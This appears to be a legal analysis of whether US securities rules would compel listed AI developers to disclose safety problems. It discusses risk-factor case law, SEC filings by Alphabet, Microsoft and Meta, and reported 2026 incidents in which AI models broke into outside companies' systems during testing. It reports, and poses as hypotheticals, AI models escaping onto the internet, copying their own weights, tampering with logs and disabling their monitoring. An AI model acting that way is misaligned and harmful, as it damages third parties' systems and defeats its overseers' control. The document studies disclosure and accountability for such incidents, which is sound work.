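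Regulation FD can also force disclosure, because a listed company that privately gives material information to favoured investors or analysts must also give it to the public. A developer that warned a large shareholder about an alarming test result could therefore have to warn everyone. The rule does not cover briefings to government testing bodies or rival laboratories, with which a developer would more often share such results.

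### When the developer's own model is the attacker

Item 1.05, which the SEC adopted in 2023, is the item on the 8-K list closest to AI safety. It requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* explains that "cybersecurity incident" has the same meaning as in Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which covers cybersecurity in the annual report. The eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* defines it as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems" that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. A registrant is a company that files reports with the SEC.

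Suppose a listed developer is testing a model on its own servers when the model gets onto the internet and shuts down a hospital's network. The event was unauthorised, since nobody at the developer approved it. Casey's *SEC Disclosure Rule Covers Accidental Data Loss* quotes the SEC as saying that an accident can count as unauthorised even without confirmed malicious activity, so the lack of a human attacker does not matter. The attack also ran through the developer's information systems, which include systems it uses but does not own, such as rented servers.

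On the natural reading of the rule, the developer has had no cybersecurity incident, because the model jeopardised the hospital's systems while the developer's own systems and data were safe. On that reading, the developer does not have to file under Item 1.05, however much damage the hospital suffers. By the same reasoning, Alphabet did not have to file over the Gemini break-ins unless they also endangered its own systems.

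The rule defines information systems as those that "the registrant" owns or uses for its own operations, which suggests that it means the systems of the company making the report. A lawyer might still argue that the phrase "a registrant's" systems covers a victim that is also a registrant. A listed victim would have to decide whether the break-in was material to its own business, and it might file an 8-K without knowing whose model had attacked it.

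Small changes in the facts can reverse the answer. The definition probably applies if the model steals passwords from the developer's own network, tampers with the developer's logs or copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, because these acts jeopardize the developer's systems or information. It would also apply if an outsider stole the weights. An attack on another company could count if that company stores the developer's data or runs systems that the developer uses. The rule could therefore cover a model that reads one confidential file at its developer but exclude a model that disables a network unconnected to the developer.

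A company must report an event that meets the definition only if the event is material. According to JD Supra, the company has four business days to file after it decides that the incident is material, not after the incident occurs. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay and cannot file late because its investigation is unfinished, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure*.

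Item 106 disclosures in the annual report have the same limit. A company must describe how it manages cybersecurity threats to its own systems and how its board oversees them. The item does not require an AI developer to explain how it protects other people's systems from its models.

Trade associations have urged the SEC to repeal Item 106 and Item 1.05 or narrow them significantly, according to LexBlog. They were responding to SEC Chairman Atkins, who invited suggestions for his review of Regulation S-K until 13 April 2026 (Jones Day, *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul*, 2026). They argued that more general items, including 105 and 303, already require companies to cover cybersecurity. If the SEC agrees, a developer whose model weights are stolen may have no fixed deadline for telling investors before its next regular report.

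### Who can enforce each duty

Who can enforce these rules depends on whether the company said nothing or said something incomplete.

| Where the duty applies | If the company says nothing | If it tells a half-truth |
|---|---|---|
| Items 105 and 303, in a 10-K or 10-Q | SEC | SEC, and investors under Rule 10b-5 |
| Items 105 and 303, in an S-1 | SEC, and investors under Section 11 | SEC, and investors under Section 11 or Rule 10b-5 |
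| Rule 12b-20 | Does not apply | SEC, and investors under Rule 10b-5 |
| Form 8-K, including Item 1.05 | SEC | SEC, and investors under Rule 10b-5 |

The Justice Department can also prosecute wilful breaches. Even before *Macquarie*, investors faced an obstacle to suing over a missing Item 1.05 report, because when the SEC (2023) created the item, it amended Rule 13a-11 so that failing to file the report is not by itself fraud under Rule 10b-5.

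The Supreme Court pointed to the SEC as the remedy for silence, but Langevoort considers that reassurance misleading. The agency reviews only a sample of filings, and it cannot know what a developer's unpublished tests found unless someone tells it. He writes that the two heavier of its three penalty tiers require a showing of fraud. This slightly overstates the limit, because the statute also allows those penalties for deliberate or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement, and a developer that knowingly left out a required fact might qualify. Still, companies fear the SEC's sanctions less than an investors' class action, and *Macquarie* removed that threat in cases of pure silence.

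Langevoort discusses a way to restore it. The SEC could require executives to certify that, to their knowledge, a report omits no material information that the rules require. An executive who signed while hiding a required fact would then have made a false statement, and investors could sue. He concedes that critics would say such a change in liability is for Congress to make. Atkins is also unlikely to pursue it, given his views on disclosure and investor lawsuits.

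### "The company knows, so it must tell"

People who expect securities law to expose safety problems often rely, at least implicitly, on an argument like this:

1. The developer's staff have found a safety problem, so the company knows about it.
2. The problem is material to investors.
3. A company must disclose every material fact that it knows.
4. It must do so promptly.
5. Its disclosure must include what the staff found.
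6. The developer must therefore promptly make the finding public.

Item 303 covers what management knows, but a testing team's results may never reach the people who write the filings. Senior executives must certify each 10-K and 10-Q to the best of their knowledge, and they must maintain controls that bring them the information they need. If a developer's safety results never reach its disclosure committee, its executives could honestly sign an incomplete report, though the developer may have violated the controls requirement.

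Under securities law, a company must disclose a material fact only if a particular rule requires it or if the company's own statements would be misleading without it. Whether a safety problem is material has to be argued case by case, and even a material one does not always have to be disclosed, so a developer that says nothing about a dangerous test result may break no rule.

A company can also usually wait until its next regular report to disclose matters outside the 8-K list. The SEC's proposal for half-yearly reporting would lengthen that wait. Public comment on the proposal closed on 6 July 2026, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*.

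Even a prompt and complete filing might leave out most of what a safety researcher needs. Items 105 and 303 concern risks to the business and effects on its results, so a developer could comply by reporting a delayed launch and the revenue it expects to lose. No securities rule requires it to publish an evaluation, a research paper or a system card (the safety report that some developers release with a model). If it does publish one, investors may rely on it, and a misleading omission could lead to a lawsuit. Publishing some results can therefore carry more legal risk than publishing none.

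## Risks described as hypothetical after they have happened

After *Macquarie*, an investor who sues under Rule 10b-5(b) over a hidden safety problem must identify a statement that the problem made misleading. Companies' risk factors contain many such statements. Suppose a bakery chain writes in its March 10-K that a fire at its only factory could interrupt supplies, when the factory had already burned down in February. The sentence is literally true, but most readers would assume that the factory is still standing.

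Lawyers use the term "hypothetical risk factor" for a risk that a company describes as something that could happen when it already has. The theory that such statements mislead investors is probably the strongest existing legal means of forcing companies to disclose known AI safety problems, because a listed company has to discuss its risks. Investors can compare each risk factor with what the company knew at the time, without having to find an SEC rule that required it to publish a test result.

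### The Google+ bug

Alphabet was the defendant in the leading case. In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had let outside developers collect private profile data for about three years. The bug exposed the data of nearly half a million users, according to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on lawsuits against company directors. Investors alleged that Google's legal and policy staff then wrote a "Privacy Bug Memo" warning that disclosure would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest", according to Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog on corporate disclosure. The investors also alleged that Google's chief executive approved a plan to keep the bug secret, and that he and Alphabet's chief executive approved closing the consumer version of Google+, which had 395 million monthly users.

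In 10-Qs filed in April and July 2018, Alphabet reported "no material changes" to the risk factors in its previous 10-K, according to the case-summary service Midpage. Alphabet had warned in that 10-K, in general terms, of what a security breach could do to its business. On 8 October the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug and the decision to hide it, and Alphabet's shares fell.

Rhode Island sued on behalf of its state employees' pension fund and lost in the district court, which found neither a misleading statement nor scienter in the complaint. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived the claim over the two 10-Qs in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). It held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk only as something that might happen, without telling them that it may already have happened.

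Alphabet had fixed the bug before it filed the first of the two reports, so it could argue that there was nothing left to report, a defence AI developers would also use. The judges answered that Google's business depends on users' trust, and that fixing the bug did not remove the consequences of having left it in place for three years. Similarly, retraining a misbehaving model or repairing a leaky test environment makes the problem less important to investors but does not by itself make it immaterial.

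Investors alleged that Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, had seen the memo's warning and still signed the 10-Qs. The judges thought this supported a strong inference of intent (scienter), which was enough at that stage of the case. They rejected the claims over Alphabet's vaguer assurances about privacy, which they considered too general for any investor to rely on.

On 7 March 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alphabet's appeal (Sherry 2022). Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether the 10-Qs had misled anyone. The Ninth Circuit had ruled only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to go ahead.

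### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The company in the Google+ case had foreseen trouble with regulators, but Facebook, now Meta, argued that it had no reason to expect any harm from the event it left out of its risk disclosures.

The researcher Aleksandr Kogan harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and sold it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which used it to build profiles of American voters for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Facebook privately asked both to delete the data, and they said they had. Investors allege that Facebook's 10-K for 2016 nevertheless described misuse of users' data by third parties as a purely hypothetical risk, according to the district court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). In March 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data. Facebook's shares fell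 by about 18%, cutting its value by roughly $100 billion, according to Midpage.

The district court dismissed the claim, partly because the public already knew of Cambridge Analytica's misconduct when Facebook filed the report. A divided Ninth Circuit panel disagreed in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023). Relying on the Alphabet ruling, the majority said that the district court's approach "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew", as The D&O Diary (2023) reported. It also held, in an opinion amended that December, that presenting a breach as hypothetical can mislead investors even if the company does not yet know how much harm will follow. The dissenting judge read the risk factor as a warning that misuse of data could damage Facebook's business, and said that no such damage had occurred when the company filed the report.

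For AI developers, the majority's reading matters more than anything in the Alphabet case, because most safety findings come before any damage to the business, and often before damage to anyone. Under that reading, a developer that warns its models "could" evade its monitoring when it has already watched one do so may have misled investors, even if it lost no customers. The dissenter would not consider the warning misleading until the developer had lost customers.

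Facebook took the case to the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice, joined by the SEC's lawyers, sided with the shareholders in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*. The justices heard arguments in early November 2024 and dismissed the case on 22 November in a single sentence, saying they should not have taken it. That left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it. The lawsuit went back to the district court, which dismissed part of the latest complaint in February 2026 and let the rest proceed, almost eight years after the shares fell.

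The SEC had acted faster, accusing Facebook in 2019 of describing the misuse of data as hypothetical for more than two years after learning of it. Facebook paid $100 million to settle. *Hypothetical Risk Factors* (2021), a note for company lawyers, uses that case and the Alphabet ruling to warn that a risk factor that was accurate in the 10-K can become misleading by the time the company refers back to it in a 10-Q.

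### Courts that read risk factors differently

Other appeals courts have been less receptive. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan and two other states, ruled on a claim against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC. Yum had warned that food safety problems could hurt its business, and investors alleged that tests had already found drug residues in chicken from its Chinese suppliers. The court held that risk factors warn of possible future harms, and that a reasonable investor would be unlikely to infer anything from them about a company's current compliance or safety. If every court followed that ruling, the theory would be almost useless against AI developers.

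The Third Circuit took a narrower approach in 2017. Globus Medical, which makes spinal implants, had warned that losing a distributor could reduce its sales when it had already decided to drop one. The court held that the warning was about a fall in sales, not the loss of a distributor, and that investors had not shown that sales were already suffering when Globus issued it. The dissenting judge in the Facebook case reasoned similarly.

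Alphabet claimed in its petition to the Supreme Court that six circuits disagreed over whether risk factors may look only to the future or must include past events. A company asking the Court to hear its case has an incentive to exaggerate such a conflict, and many of the cases depended on how specific the warning was and how certain the harm looked. Still, the Sixth and Ninth Circuits do differ, and the difference favours investors in AI companies because Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California or Washington state, which are in the Ninth Circuit. SpaceX is based in Texas, which is in the Fifth.

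### The SolarWinds cases

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold software that businesses and governments used to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in its updates, and thousands of customers installed them before the attack was discovered in December 2020. The SEC brought two sets of cases over what companies told investors about the attack.

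In October 2024 the SEC settled with four companies whose own systems the same hackers had entered. The companies paid nearly $7 million in total and did not admit wrongdoing. Unisys, an IT company, paid $4 million. The SEC said Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which the hackers had taken gigabytes of data. According to the SEC, the communications company Avaya reported access to a limited number of emails when it knew that the hackers had also reached at least 145 files. The SEC also said that Check Point had described its intrusion in generic terms and that Mimecast had left out how much the hackers had taken.

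Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They considered the missing details immaterial and predicted that frightened companies would fill their risk factors with trivial incidents. Their objection has some force for AI, where a large developer might see thousands of odd test results in a year, but less in a case like Unisys, which left out the intrusions altogether.

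In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York dismissed most of the SEC's other case, against SolarWinds itself and its head of security, including the claim over risk factors. SolarWinds had bluntly warned investors that hackers could penetrate its systems, he reasoned, and two earlier incidents at customers did not oblige it to rewrite the warning. He added that very specific warnings could help attackers. AI developers could make a similar argument about tests of dangerous capabilities. He let the SEC pursue its claim that SolarWinds had misrepresented its security practices on its website, but in November 2025, under Chairman Atkins, the SEC dropped the case for good.

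Unisys and SolarWinds differ partly in what they knew. SolarWinds had seen warning signs but had not identified their common cause, whereas Unisys knew that intruders had been inside its network. A developer with a few ambiguous test runs looks more like SolarWinds, and one that has confirmed a break-in looks more like Unisys.

### Why the safe harbour does not help much

Companies often answer these claims by pointing to the safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which Congress created in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 so that fear of lawsuits would not stop managers from giving forecasts. It covers projections of revenue, plans for products, predictions of future performance and the assumptions behind them.

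The safe harbour protects a company's forecast in two main cases. The company can label the forecast as forward-looking and attach "meaningful" cautionary statements, which name the important factors that could make it wrong. The forecast is also protected if the investor fails to prove that whoever made it actually knew it was false. The protection applies only in private lawsuits, so it does not limit the SEC. It also does not cover initial public offerings, so SpaceX and Anthropic could not use it for their prospectuses when they went public.

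The safe harbour does not protect statements about the present or the past. Suppose a developer writes, "Our models could enter other companies' systems during testing, which would harm our reputation." The prediction about reputation is forward-looking. If the sentence also implies that no model has yet entered anyone's systems, that implied claim is about the past and was already true or false when the company filed the report.

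Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for April to June includes statements about the company's "actual or potential risk and liability exposures" among those it calls forward-looking. An actual exposure already exists, and the label does not make it hypothetical.

A company that knows of a safety problem can lose the legal safe harbour that normally protects forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings. Harman, a maker of audio and navigation equipment, had forecast sales and warned that its inventory might become obsolete, but investors alleged that much of it already was. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in their case that a warning is not meaningful if it is misleading in light of existing facts. By the same reasoning, a developer that forecasts a spring launch and warns that testing "could" cause delays may lose the safe harbour if the model has already failed its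 tests.

### The break-ins of 2026 and the filing calendar

The Gemini break-ins resemble the Google+ affair in that Google learned of a security problem and kept quiet, and the *Wall Street Journal* made it public. The timing was different, as it was in the case of Meta, which had also hired Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all the break-ins took place in May, and that Irregular regarded those at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as a single issue and told the developers in late July.

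| 2026 | Alphabet (Google) | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| May | Gemini enters the systems of three companies | Muse Spark 1.1 enters the systems of one company |
| 22 July | Publishes second-quarter results | |
| 29 July | | Publishes second-quarter results, with the 10-Q to follow |
| Late July | Learns of the break-ins from Irregular | Learns of the break-in from Irregular |
| 5 August | | Confirms the break-in after a press report |
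| 10 August | Last day to file the 10-Q for April to June | Last day to file the 10-Q for April to June |
| 18 September | Confirms the break-ins after a press report | |
| 28 October | Publishes third-quarter results | |

The key document for investors is Alphabet's 10-Q for April to June. Its risk factors section refers to the 10-K for 2025 and then lists "material changes to our risk factors". The changes concern spending on new businesses, access to finance, privacy law and the issue of new shares. None mentions a model entering outside systems. The closest passage warns that new products, AI products among them, bring ethical, legal and other "challenges" that could harm Alphabet's brands. Another mentions the risk of "inadvertent disclosure of confidential information or personal data" through the use of AI.

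Google probably didn't know about the break-ins when Alphabet filed that report. Alphabet normally files its 10-Q within a day or so of its results, which it published on 22 July (Alphabet, 2026), and Irregular informed Google at the end of the month, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. But Google may have known earlier, because it said only that it detected the incidents in July and opened an investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. If it knew before the filing, its position would resemble that of 2018. A lawsuit could depend on which day in July somebody at Google first understood what had happened, and on whether that person told the people who prepare the filings.

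Alphabet announced its third-quarter results on 28 October, almost six weeks after Google had confirmed the main facts of the break-ins. Investors would therefore struggle to argue that a later filing hid those facts, even though the Ninth Circuit rejected Facebook's argument that earlier publicity made its risk factors harmless.

Google's silence thus seems to have fallen between two reports. Google kept the problem secret for 49 days from the end of July, and a company that files every 91 days has only about a 54% chance of filing during a period of that length. With half-yearly reports, which the SEC has proposed to allow, the chance would be about 27%. The theory works best against secrets that last for months, like the one over Google+, which spanned two 10-Qs.

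Alphabet may have made another kind of statement in those seven weeks. In June it set up a programme to sell up to $40 billion of new shares gradually on the open market. The prospectus for such a programme normally incorporates the company's latest 10-K and 10-Q, so selling shares under it in effect repeats those filings' risk factors to buyers. If Alphabet sold any shares in August or early September, it knew about the break-ins at the time and the public did not. Buyers in an offering can sue under the Securities Act without proving scienter. But they must usually show that their shares came from the offering, which is hard because Alphabet already has more than 11 billion Class A and Class C shares outstanding.

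Meta's timing was tighter than Alphabet's. On 29 July, Meta (2026) listed "security breaches" among the risks in its results announcement and said its 10-Q would follow. It had filed the previous one on 30 April, so if it kept to a similar schedule, it filed the new one at about the time Irregular was telling developers about the break-ins. Unlike Alphabet, Meta prints its risk factors in full every quarter, and in its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March they take up 37 pages. Meta therefore makes each statement anew and cannot say it merely referred to an old list.

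Even so, Meta publicly acknowledged the break-in within days. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed it on 5 August and said the company was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Only people who bought shares between the filing of the 10-Q and 5 August could claim that the filing misled them, and few lawyers would find that group worth representing.

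### What an investor would still have to prove

Even if an investor showed that Google knew of the incident before Alphabet filed, she would also need a risk factor that described the danger as hypothetical. Facebook had warned that its users' data could be misused when it already had been. Alphabet's sentence about "challenges" that could harm its brands is much vaguer, and its lawyers would argue that no reader could infer from it whether a model had ever broken into a stranger's computer. A developer that had specifically warned of break-ins during testing would be easier to sue, so this theory of liability gives companies a reason to keep their warnings general.

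Materiality would be harder to prove. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If dealing with the break-ins cost it $10 million, which is an invented and probably generous figure, that would be about 0.025% of the quarter's profit. Alphabet's lawyers could also use Constantin's argument that one badly configured test environment is mostly evidence about a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of four models would be evidence about the models. By September investors already knew about the other three developers, so news of a fourth changed the total mix of information less than the first report had.

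The investor could reply that the break-ins might put customers off Google's AI agents. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source familiar with Meta's break-in, who said that models were becoming so capable that evaluations had to become much more complex, which left room for mistakes. If so, the problem is likely to recur, which would make it easier to call material than a single accident at a supplier.

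Showing scienter would depend on internal documents. In a private suit, the complaint must set out facts that make an inference of intent or serious recklessness at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Google says it did not think the incident needed disclosure because Gemini's safety mechanisms stopped the model. In 2018, investors could answer Google with the Privacy Bug Memo, in which its own staff had predicted trouble, but they knew of the memo only because someone had leaked it to a newspaper. Without a similar document, a judge could easily accept that Google's managers honestly thought the break-ins were trivial.

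An investor must also show that the shares fell because the truth came out, and must separate that effect from everything else that moved the market. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alphabet's shares fell from $320 to $316 on the news while similar companies fell by 1%. The market would account for $3.20 of the $4 fall, leaving 80 cents a share, so an investor with 100 shares could claim at most $80. Alphabet's shares did drop by about 9% in after-hours trading on 28 October, but that followed disappointing revenue, as the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reported, so an investor could not blame it on Gemini. Share prices are also an unreliable measure of bad news. Facebook's shares did not fall immediately in June 2018, when the *New York Times* revealed that the company had given certain partners deep access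 to data about users' friends.

Regulators and prosecutors do not need a fall in the share price to act. By 5 August, when Meta confirmed its break-in, a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about a separate breach, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. OpenAI is private, so the request does not concern risk factors, but it would preserve the kind of internal record that decided the Alphabet appeal. The SEC could make the same request of Alphabet or Meta. It can also bring some claims for negligence, without proving scienter, though under Atkins it has shown little interest in cases of this kind.

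## General warnings and specific disclosure at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

A company can avoid most lawsuits over hypothetical risk factors by telling investors what has already gone wrong or by wording its warnings so generally that no event contradicts them. Lawyers call such general warnings boilerplate, meaning wording that could appear in many companies' filings year after year and reveals nothing about the company that files it.

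A boilerplate warning, to invent an example, would be "Our models may behave in unexpected ways, which could harm our reputation." A specific disclosure, also invented, would be "In March our newest model disabled its monitoring in 3 of 1,000 tests, and we have postponed its release." Investors could compare the specific disclosure with the next report and question the chief executive about it, and safety researchers would learn from it too.

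Companies have good reasons to prefer boilerplate. A specific statement can turn out to be wrong or incomplete, and customers and rivals will read it. Judges also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements, as the Ninth Circuit did with claims about Alphabet's general assurances on privacy.

### The 2020 rewrite of Item 105

The SEC tried to reduce boilerplate in August 2020 by amending Item 105, the risk-factor rule. Companies must now discuss their material risks instead of their "most significant" ones, a change the SEC hoped would lead them to leave out immaterial risks. If the risk-factor section runs to more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. The rule discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and companies that list them anyway must put them at the end of the section under the heading "General Risk Factors".

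The SEC encourages companies to keep the risk factors section short but doesn't limit its length. In Meta's *Form 10-K* (2025), the section runs from page 14 to page 49, so Meta had to add a two-page summary.

Developers can also easily avoid having a warning classed as generic. A warning that AI models may produce harmful content would not apply to a bakery chain, so a developer can keep it among its main risks even if every other developer gives the same warning.

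### What the three companies write about AI

Alphabet's latest 10-K covers 2025, and Microsoft's covers the year to June 2026. The Meta wording below comes from its 10-K for 2024, which Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues analysed in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). Meta filed a newer 10-K on 29 January 2026, so the wording may have changed.

| Kind of safety problem | Alphabet, 10-K for 2025 | Microsoft, 10-K to June 2026 | Meta, 10-K for 2024 |
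|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Says outsiders may use AI to break into systems, but not what its own models can do | Says its AI products "may be misused", but not what they can do | Nothing |
| Harmful tendency | Warns of "unintended consequences" of its AI tools | Admits that its AI sometimes acts against its policies | Mentions "significant risks" in developing AI |
| Failing safeguard | May not find or fix all AI failures "before they arise" | Its efforts to prevent misuse "may not be successful" | May lack "insight into, or control over" what outsiders do with its AI |
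| Incident | No AI incident described | Says "instances" have happened, but describes none | General or hypothetical wording |

The two-paragraph AI risk factor in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* lists about ten kinds of issue, including harmful content, discrimination, defamation and cybersecurity, but names no model, test result or incident. Alphabet filed the 10-K before the Gemini break-ins, so it could not have mentioned them.

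The passage most relevant to those break-ins is in a different risk factor, on data privacy and security. Alphabet says it may judge some security issues immaterial when they occur, but that a series of related issues may prove material "in the aggregate". Google said that the Gemini break-ins caused no harm. If its models got into outside systems again, an investor could cite this passage to argue that the incidents should be weighed together.

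Microsoft goes further than Alphabet by saying that it has had, and expects to keep having, cases in which its AI produces unintended consequences or operates "in a manner inconsistent with our responsible AI policies and practices". This admission would make it hard for investors to claim that Microsoft presented an existing problem as hypothetical. But they cannot tell from it whether a chatbot was rude to a customer or an agent deleted a company's files, or how often such things happen.

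Wording like that lets a company comply with the rulings in the Google+ and Cambridge Analytica cases while revealing very little. Replacing "could" with "has and may continue to" makes the sentence true but no more informative about any particular event.

Microsoft also introduces its risk factors with a notice that past events appear "by way of example only", and that the section does not represent whether such matters have occurred before. The notice seems designed to defeat the argument that warning of a future event implies it has not already happened. It might help where a warning is vague, but it would probably help less if Microsoft had warned that a model could break into outside systems when one already had. A judge could find that a general notice on an earlier page does not correct a specific false impression.

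Microsoft's AI risk factor no longer names OpenAI, so readers can't tell whose models it mainly concerns. The previous year's *Risk Factors* named OpenAI as a strategic partner whose AI Microsoft used in its products, while the 2026 version refers only to "third parties". Microsoft may simply be using more suppliers, and it still names OpenAI in a separate warning about acquisitions and alliances.

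### The same companies can be specific

These companies choose to be vague, since they describe other problems in detail. In the same 10-K, Microsoft explains that in late November 2023, hackers linked to a foreign state broke into an old test account by password spraying, or trying common passwords on many accounts. They used the account to get into Microsoft's email, then used information they found there to reach some of its source code and internal systems. Microsoft adds that the hackers could still use the information and that the incident may continue to damage its reputation.

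Alphabet is similarly specific about lawsuits. It reports that a court ruled against Google over its search business in August 2024 and that the final judgment came in December 2025. It also lists some of the remedies imposed, including a duty to share certain search data with competitors.

In both cases the information was public before it appeared in the 10-K. The Alphabet rulings came from open court, and Microsoft had reported the hack in January 2024 in an 8-K under Item 1.05, which covers cybersecurity incidents. Two examples are not conclusive, but they suggest that companies mostly use risk factors to repeat specific facts that have already come out some other way. If so, a general duty to describe material risks is unlikely to bring an AI safety problem to light first. A rule about a particular kind of event, such as Item 1.05, would be more likely to do so.

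### What the safety reports contain that the filings leave out

Developers publish much more about their models outside their SEC filings. Google's 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed an internal alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets that threshold below the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger protections, to give early warning that a later model may reach that level. Alphabet's 10-K for the same year lists "cybersecurity" among AI issues but does not mention the threshold.

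Under its Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, Microsoft tracks whether its most advanced models can help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or do complex work on their own. In its AI risk factor, Microsoft comes closest to addressing the last of these when it says that autonomous agents may need human oversight. Meta published a framework in the same month, a few days after its 10-K for 2024. In it, Meta said it would stop developing a model that could enable certain catastrophic attacks if it could not reduce the risk. Investors might well want to know that Meta could abandon an expensive model for that reason.

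Some of what companies publish about safety, however, describes their process without giving results. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) explains that Google tests its models with automated evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and that it adds safety filters. Readers cannot tell from it how often the filters fail.

The filings add little technical information, but they contain admissions about business risk that a model card would normally leave out. In its 10-K, Alphabet tells investors that it may fail to spot problems before they arise. It also lists California's and New York's frontier AI laws, which require developers to report on safety, among those that could cost it money, but does not say what it would report under them.

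Statements in a 10-K also carry more legal weight than those in a model card on a company's website. Both Alphabet and Microsoft say that the information on their websites is not part of their SEC filings. Rule 10b-5 can still cover a misleading model card. But when a company sells new shares, as under Alphabet's $40 billion programme, buyers could sue under the Securities Act over a misleading 10-K that the prospectus incorporates, but not over a model card left out of the prospectus.

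### Counting AI warnings across thousands of companies

These three companies may be unusual, so researchers have looked at many more. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University collected the 10-Ks that US listed companies filed for 2020 to 2024, more than 30,000 in all. They searched for words such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot" and found about 50,700 different sentences. To check the search, they read a random sample of 385 matches, and only two were unrelated to AI.

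The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, which suggests that many were warning about a technology they hardly used. The average company wrote 2.7 sentences about AI risk.

Counts for the largest companies are higher. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in October 2025 that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. The most common risk was damage to reputation, which 38% of them mentioned.

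The Maastricht researchers then read the sentences from 50 companies' 2024 filings and sorted them by type of risk. The 50 were the ten largest US technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and two random groups of 20. Two researchers labelled each sentence separately and agreed in 82% to 95.5% of cases, depending on the category.

| Group | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
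|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Random companies | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Companies that mention AI only as a risk | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The figures are average numbers of sentences per filing. The societal category covers cyberattacks, privacy, discrimination, misuse and technical failures, so most of what a safety researcher would look for is in the last column. The large technology companies wrote about twice as much on legal risk. When they discussed harm to society, they often attributed it to other people's misuse of AI and seldom to their own development of it.

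None of the 50 companies disclosed anything about dangerous capabilities. This result matters only for the handful that build powerful models, because the sample also includes companies with no such capabilities to disclose, such as a helium producer and an operator of Bitcoin machines. For that handful, the result is consistent with the table of wording from Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. In the table, only Microsoft and Alphabet come close to discussing dangerous capabilities, and both write about what other people might do with AI.

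### What the counts miss

A word count gives longer disclosures a higher score. If one developer writes ten sentences saying that AI could cause various harms, and another writes a single sentence giving the failure rate of its main safety filter, the first has ten times as many mentions even though the second has told investors much more.

The search can also miss the most useful sentences. For example, "Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test" contains none of the terms on the Maastricht list. The researchers acknowledge that their method may overlook relevant statements, but this probably matters little for most companies, because they rarely name a model.

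The ranking also depends on whether a study counts companies or sentences. Reputation ranks first in the Conference Board's count of companies and last in the Maastricht count of sentences. Both counts could be right, since a company can mention its reputation briefly and then write three paragraphs about new regulations. The two groups may also have labelled the same sentences differently, because nearly every warning about AI ends with possible harm to the company's reputation.

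Some accounting researchers use software that measures how specific a passage is by counting names, dates and amounts. This software would correctly rate Microsoft's account of the password attack as specific. But it would also give a high score to Alphabet's statement that US state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, which contains nothing about Alphabet's models. The Maastricht team did not use such a measure, so their finding that much of the language is boilerplate is based on their own reading.

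None of these methods can detect an omission. A program could not find out from Alphabet's filings alone that Gemini had broken into three companies. It would also need Google's internal records or a newspaper report. Researchers could learn more by comparing each filing with what the company had published or admitted elsewhere by the same date, but this is slow and would still miss any problem the developer had kept entirely secret.

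### The proposal for an AI disclosure rule

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend that the agency ask for new disclosure about AI, according to its *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. Congress created the committee in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to represent investors' views to the agency.

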